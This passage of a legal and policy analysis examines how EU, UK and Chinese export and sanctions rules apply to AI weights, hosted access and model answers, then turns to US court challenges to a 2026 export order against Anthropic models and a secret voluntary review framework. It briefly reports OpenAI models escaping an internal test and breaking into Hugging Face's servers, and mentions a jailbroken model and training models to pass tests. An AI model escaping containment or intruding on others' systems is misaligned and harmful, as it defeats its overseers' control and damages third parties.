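As with American sanctions, the EU did not have to decide whether a prompt and its answer count as an export, and providers do not have to check each answer for controlled technology.

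The ban covers the Russian government and companies or other organisations established in Russia, but not private individuals. A student in Moscow can still use a French chatbot for her essays. If she used it for her employer's work, the company would be getting the service indirectly, which the ban also forbids, though the provider might be unable to tell.

A Russian group's subsidiary in Kazakhstan can buy access too, unless the service is really for the benefit of the parent in Russia. A foreign branch that is not a separate company counts as Russian. The Commission does not mention free AI accounts, but it treats free legal advice to Russian companies as banned, and the same reasoning would cover a free chatbot account for a Russian business.

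EU nationals have to obey the ban wherever they live, and an EU provider cannot avoid it by serving Russian customers through a subsidiary elsewhere. A Chinese developer with no business in the EU does not have to obey it. The ban therefore cannot by itself keep capable AI out of Russia, because a Russian company that loses access to a French model can use a Chinese one or download a model with published weights.

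Most of the exceptions require permission from a national authority. Providers can request it for humanitarian work, groups that promote democracy in Russia, embassies, and systems critical to health and safety. They can also request it to serve Russian companies owned by EU or partner-country businesses, and Russians who contribute to international open-source projects. The only automatic exception for AI services covers certain EU nationals who lived in Russia before the 2022 invasion and work for such foreign-owned companies. An automatic exception for public health emergencies applies to engineering and satellite services, but not to AI.

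The Commission explains that each national authority must judge applications case by case and that its permission is valid only in its own country. A provider with offices in Paris and Berlin might therefore have to apply twice to help the same charity. The EU has no equivalent of OFAC's general licences.

The EU has kept the ban but changed its rules. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) added outsourced cybersecurity services to the list. A July amendment, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), gives companies until the end of 2027 to get permission for services they need while leaving Russia.

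### British law depends on where the reader is

The UK kept the EU's dual-use rules in its own law after Brexit, and its officials have explained more fully how those rules apply online. Under the government's guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), a transfer takes place when someone overseas gets access to controlled technology, regardless of where the server is.

A British engineer who opens controlled drawings on her company's network during a trip to Nairobi needs a licence, even if nobody else sees them. Uploading the same drawings to a server in Ireland requires no licence if only people in the UK open them. Nationality generally doesn't matter, so a Kenyan colleague in Manchester can read them without a licence unless they are meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

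This approach could make it easier for a British developer to serve foreign customers from data centres near them. American law probably treats weights as exported once a developer decrypts them on a server in Singapore. Under the British guidance, the developer may not have transferred anything if only its staff in the UK can access the weights. But the guidance was written for documents that people store and read, and it is less clear how it applies to weights that foreign chips are using to answer foreign customers.

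Customers who use the model do not see the weights, so their use is probably not a transfer either. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) reports that a case study in the guidance treats hosted software much as BIS did in its letters.

The guidance is more useful on a model's answers, because it covers phone and video calls in which someone reads out a controlled document or describes it well enough to achieve "substantially the same result". A model that explains the contents of a controlled drawing to a user in Malaysia does the same thing in writing. As in the United States, the rules apply only to controlled information and exclude material in the public domain.

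The UK's sanctions on Russia address AI less directly than the EU's. They ban IT consultancy and design services, along with some business and industrial software, but at the end of 2025 they had no entry for AI models. A British company could therefore probably have given a Russian firm access to a general-purpose chatbot when a French competitor had to refuse. The British rules are stricter in one way, because the ban on IT services also covers supply to individuals living in Russia.

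### China's law covers services

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies to goods, technologies and services that affect national security. It covers moving a controlled item out of China and, for Chinese companies and citizens, providing one to a foreigner. China's government could control a hosted model by putting the service on a list, whereas BIS has to argue that the model is an item and that using it is an export. The law also lets the government impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years.

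China does not appear to have used either power against foreign users of Chinese models. The closest restrictions are in a separate list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including speech synthesis, voice interaction with computers, and systems that recommend content based on a user's data. Exporters need a licence to transfer restricted technologies abroad.

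China's handling of TikTok helps show what it counts as a transfer. In 2023 the Commerce Ministry said that selling the app would involve exporting technology and would need approval, but China did not require a licence to let hundreds of millions of foreigners use TikTok's recommendations every day. By the same reasoning, a Chinese developer would not need a licence to let foreigners use its chatbot, but it might need one to sell its weights or training methods to a foreign buyer if a catalogue entry covered them.

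The catalogue has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights either. Alibaba has released speech models that anyone can download, although the catalogue lists speech recognition. Publishing a file for everyone may not count as the kind of commercial transfer the catalogue regulates, or officials may have chosen not to object. They have taken more interest in sales of whole companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, complied with the rules on exporting technology.

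China's main rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to services offered to the public inside China and let the authorities block foreign services that do not comply. The rules do not cover a Chinese company that serves only customers abroad.

### No agreed control on weights

The EU and UK control lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement that also shaped the American rules on hacking tools. According to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, the EU adopts the arrangement's standards, adds to them, and makes them binding in every member state. The Wassenaar list includes "neural computers", a category of hardware, and tools for controlling intrusion software, but it has no entry for model weights. The United States created its own entry for weights in January 2025 without waiting for an international agreement, and has since repealed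 it.

Such an agreement would be difficult because the members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. China is not a member. A smaller group could adopt matching controls, as several countries did for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment in 2024. That would cover most of the closed models that compete with American ones, except the Chinese ones.

| Law | Weights | Access to a hosted model | Answers |
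|---|---|---|---|
| EU dual-use regulation | Covered when sent or made available abroad, but not listed | Probably not an export | Only if they contain controlled technology |
| EU sanctions on Russia | Not mentioned by name | Banned for the Russian government and organisations | Banned as part of the service |
| UK export control | Covered when someone overseas can open them, but not listed | Probably not a transfer | Only if they contain controlled technology |
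| Chinese export law | Could be listed, and some AI technologies are restricted | Could be listed as a service, but apparently is not | Only if they contain controlled technology |

### Was the June shutdown a "kill switch"?

European politicians across party lines treated the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as proof that Europe depended too heavily on American technology. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", meaning Washington's power to turn off Europe's digital services. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a digital colony.

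*The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Al Carns, Britain's former armed forces minister, said researchers, companies and hospitals had all lost a model they were studying or testing. It also cites a Wired report that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology providers or planning to leave. Both that movement and the European Commission's proposals to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI began before the order.

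Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that "kill switch" is the wrong name for what happened. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. They had no quick legal way to force that, so they used export controls, which apply only to foreigners. On this account, the order covered only foreigners because of the law officials used, not because the government wanted to cut off Europe in particular. Christakis still criticises the order because it shut out French and British security teams but did nothing about Americans who wanted to misuse the model.

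The evidence supports Christakis's view that the US government did not originally intend to keep Mythos 5 for Americans, but later events weaken the claim that everyone was treated alike. The Commerce Department's second letter, of 26 June, restored access only for a list of approved American organisations. European organisations had to wait for the third letter, four days later.

The dispute is partly about what the phrase means. Christakis uses it for a weapon aimed at Europe, while CEPA (2026), a think tank on transatlantic relations, uses it for the ability to cut off access alone. CEPA concludes that allied governments now know Washington can do so without warning. The second meaning matters more to a hospital deciding whether to build its systems on an American model. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, but thinks Europe would be making a mistake if it gave up the strongest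 models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The EU had itself used access to AI as a tool of foreign policy against Russia seven months earlier. It published the text, gave providers a month to comply and listed the grounds for exceptions. A European government would find it hard to copy the June order as quickly, because new EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member states.

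## Can an access order be challenged, and what if nobody sues?

A developer that receives an export order, or a customer who loses a service because of one, can sue, but Congress has barred the usual kind of lawsuit against federal agencies. The challenger has to argue that the order violated the Constitution or went far beyond the powers Congress granted, and judges rarely accept the second argument. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June 2026 order but dropped the case before any judge ruled. The government has since relied on private understandings with developers, which leave courts even less to review.

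### The route Congress closed

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law. It generally requires agencies to ask for public comments before adopting a rule, and it lets a judge set aside a decision that is unlawful or poorly reasoned. The agency must also give the judge the documents behind its decision.

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts "the functions exercised under" ECRA from these provisions. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, the 1979 export statute already exempted Commerce from judicial review under the APA, and no other major export control law did so.

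Congress kept exceptions for civil penalties and for the rules against joining foreign boycotts. A developer could therefore ignore an order, wait for Commerce to impose a fine and contest it at a hearing. Few companies would try this, because a wilful violation is also a crime.

Someone challenging the June export order could not count on seeing Commerce's documents, whereas the government had to submit its record when Anthropic sued the Pentagon in California. In early 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" in the opening lines of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). She ruled against the government in August, finding that it wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, according to Huamani's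 *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Constitutional claims remain available, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress says so clearly. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules was a constitutional claim. Anthropic could also have argued that 90 minutes' notice and no hearing denied it due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure. The government would reply that it may act before holding a hearing in an emergency, and that nobody has a right to trade with foreigners, as the Supreme Court said in a 1904 case about imported tea. That reply is weaker when applied to Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

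### Proving that BIS exceeded its powers

The other surviving claim is that an agency acted beyond its powers (*ultra vires*). Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, made this claim after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company pointed out that ECRA's provision on the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights.

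In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the argument. The company had to show that BIS had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, so an ordinary misreading of the law was not enough. Katsas repeated an earlier judge's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. The court gave the government extra leeway because the case involved foreign policy and national security. ECRA also lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

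In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the test just as narrow. Texas and a local landowner had challenged a licence to store nuclear waste, and the Court held that they were presenting an ordinary dispute about an agency's authority as something more serious.

Under this test, the strongest legal argument against the June order is one of the hardest to win in court. It depends on the word "actual" in BIS's definition of export, which is in a regulation, and Katsas doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own rules. The objection that section 744.22 covers only "specific exports" also relies on a regulation. The statute, ECRA, does not prohibit BIS from treating remote use as an export.

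The objection that Commerce skipped the interagency process in section 4817 would be stronger because it is based on the statute. But a judge might see that process as a condition on one power rather than a prohibition. The government could also rely on section 744.22 or the catch-all clause, so a challenger would have to defeat every ground.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

*Loper Bright* ended the approach set out in *Chevron* (1984), under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Moloney (2025), a law student's article, calls the change "particularly concerning" for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List.

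The danger to BIS seems smaller than that. *Loper Bright* interpreted section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts BIS's actions under it from that section. Katsas had already described the *ultra vires* test as harder on challengers than *Chevron* was, so the end of *Chevron* does not remove that test, and the Supreme Court applied it again a year after *Loper Bright*. A challenger could answer that judges' duty to interpret the law is much older than the APA, but would have to persuade a court bound by *Changji Esquel*.

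*Loper Bright* matters more for sanctions, because ECRA's exemption does not cover OFAC. A user cut off by a sanctions order could ask a judge to decide independently what IEEPA allows. An access ban based on sanctions would therefore be easier to contest, even though sanctions are the better legal basis for controlling a service.

Judges may also defer to the government on the facts, regardless of who interprets the statute. In September 2026 the appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel Pentagon designation of Anthropic under a different law. According to Krumins and Ligon's summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court reasoned in part that the risks of new technology were within the defence secretary's responsibility. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The same court would have heard any appeal in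 Legion's lawsuit over the June export order, which was also filed in Washington.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, so the order covered part of its team. Legion sued on 23 June, asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

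The complaint alleged that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). One claim relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Another relied on the APA, but section 4821 exempts functions "exercised under" ECRA and would probably have defeated that claim. Legion could have replied that an order ECRA does not authorise is not such a function, but on that reading section 4821 would protect BIS only when BIS would have won anyway.

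Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, which three justices had relied on in the tariff case. A statute's silence on hosted models weighs against the government under that doctrine but against the challenger under the *ultra vires* test. Legion's case might have shown which approach a court would follow under ECRA.

Commerce had addressed its order to Anthropic, so Legion also needed to show that a customer may sue over an order to its supplier. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could fix. Legion's injury was clear, and the order directly caused it for the company's Canadian developers. Its American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to shut everyone out, but the government could have predicted that. In 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel companies challenge the approval of emission rules that applied only to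 car makers, because more electric cars predictably mean lower petrol sales.

The nuclear waste ruling would not have barred Legion from suing for being an outsider. The ruling rested largely on a statute that lets only a "party" to the licensing proceeding seek review, and ECRA has no such clause. So a customer can probably sue, but it faces the same narrow test as the developer.

### Why the case ended without a ruling

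Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it could use the models again. Legion's lawyers were from Spencer Fane, whose *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that the case "was never just about Legion". No judge decided whether the order was lawful, or even whether Legion had the right to sue.

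Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his place on the No Fly List, and officials then took him off it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go on because the government had not shown that it would not put him back for the same reasons. Commerce likewise kept the right to reimpose its licence requirement on Anthropic. But a small company whose product works again has little reason to keep paying lawyers, and a judge might still have found the threat to Legion too remote, as happened to Bernstein in 2003.

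Anthropic was better placed to sue but did not, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. During Legion's lawsuit, it publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Negotiation restored access to the models in 18 days, whereas Judge Lin's August ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A developer also has to deal with the same officials over its next model.

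### A voluntary scheme

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the order to Anthropic, offers developers a way to avoid such disputes. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, describes its main provisions in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Federal agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of which AI models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define, and to design a voluntary framework for those models. Developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and "trusted partners" could receive it before the public did. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days.

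The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) observes that the order also creates what a mandatory system would need, an official test of when a model becomes dangerous.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended its briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

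The framework excludes open models, and Axios reports that nothing in it restricts them after release. The government therefore reviews models it could later ask a developer to withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can recall. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that officials were considering including open models.

For foreign users, the most important gap is who counts as a trusted partner. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. In October, Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British testing body or a French hospital therefore cannot find out whether it is waiting for access because of a rule, a request or the developer's own choice.

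### Is it still voluntary?

On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked it to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the group as apparently a small set of American companies. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. For about 12 days, then, the government kept most foreign customers, and most Americans, from using GPT-5.6 without imposing a licence requirement or issuing any formal order they could challenge.

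Officials have said openly that they can put pressure on companies that refuse their requests. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House in July that companies know the agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order, S&P Global reports. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited the order to Anthropic as proof, saying that it came within two hours of the company's refusal to withdraw a jailbroken model.

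In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now in effect licenses AI models. No single step amounts to licensing, he writes, but the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. This description fits GPT-5.6 well but is harder to apply to later releases, because outsiders cannot see what the government asked for or whether a developer ever refused.

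### Speed against fairness

The best defence of informal control is that AI moves faster than rule-making. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a published rule could be out of date before it took effect. An agreement can also be milder than an order. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for most customers but never had to switch it off, which did less damage than the Anthropic shutdown. The risks are also real, as OpenAI models showed in July 2026 when they escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, quoted in its *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), approved of the executive order for keeping reviews voluntary but warned that it could become a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

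Secrecy makes that outcome more likely. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that companies without a briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Conner's worst case is political favoritism. For example, the government could treat one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, and nobody outside would know. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but nothing public would prevent it.

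Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and a framework that is still changing. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but they don't explain why the procedure must be secret too. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, accepts keeping the questions secret but not the procedure. Companies in other industries know how an inspection works without knowing exactly what the inspector will check.

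A written process can also be fast. Rasser proposes an agency that would have 72 hours to check a specific claim about a jailbreak and impose a temporary, proportionate measure. It would then have 30 days to publish its reasons, and the measure would lapse if it missed the deadline. The agency could work that fast only if it had already tested the model before release, so the plan depends on the kind of mandatory review that the executive order disclaims. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. The critics mainly object to how the government decides, not to its power to act.

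Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not extend to that act. The group is seeking the framework's text, legal basis and criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified tests. It argues in its complaint that "courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The agencies may still withhold some records, such as companies' confidential information, so a win might produce only part of the framework.

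### When pressure becomes unlawful

Officials may ask a company to do something and argue for it in public, but they may not use threats to make a company suppress speech that the government dislikes. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, had offered to overlook some insurers' legal violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment.

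To decide whether a government request is coercive, courts look at the official's words, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. By those measures, the government's requests to AI developers look coercive. BIS can impose a licence requirement overnight, Kessler and Michael have both mentioned that power, and OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were still offline.

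But *Vullo* protects speech, not every business decision. If officials ask a developer to delay a model for two weeks while they test whether it can hack into power companies, they are not trying to silence an opinion. If officials made release depend on how the model answers questions about the president, the case would be much closer to *Vullo*. The same is true of an export order that punished a developer for criticising the government, which resembles what Judge Lin found in the Pentagon dispute.

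Customers who lose access could sometimes bring the claim themselves. The NRA sued even though Vullo had pressured the insurers. In 1963 the Supreme Court likewise let publishers sue over notices in which a Rhode Island commission urged a book distributor not to sell certain titles.

But customers have to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because the platforms might have removed the posts anyway. GPT-5.6 users could have pointed to OpenAI's statement that the government had asked for the limited release. If a developer delays a model without explaining why, its customers won't have that evidence.
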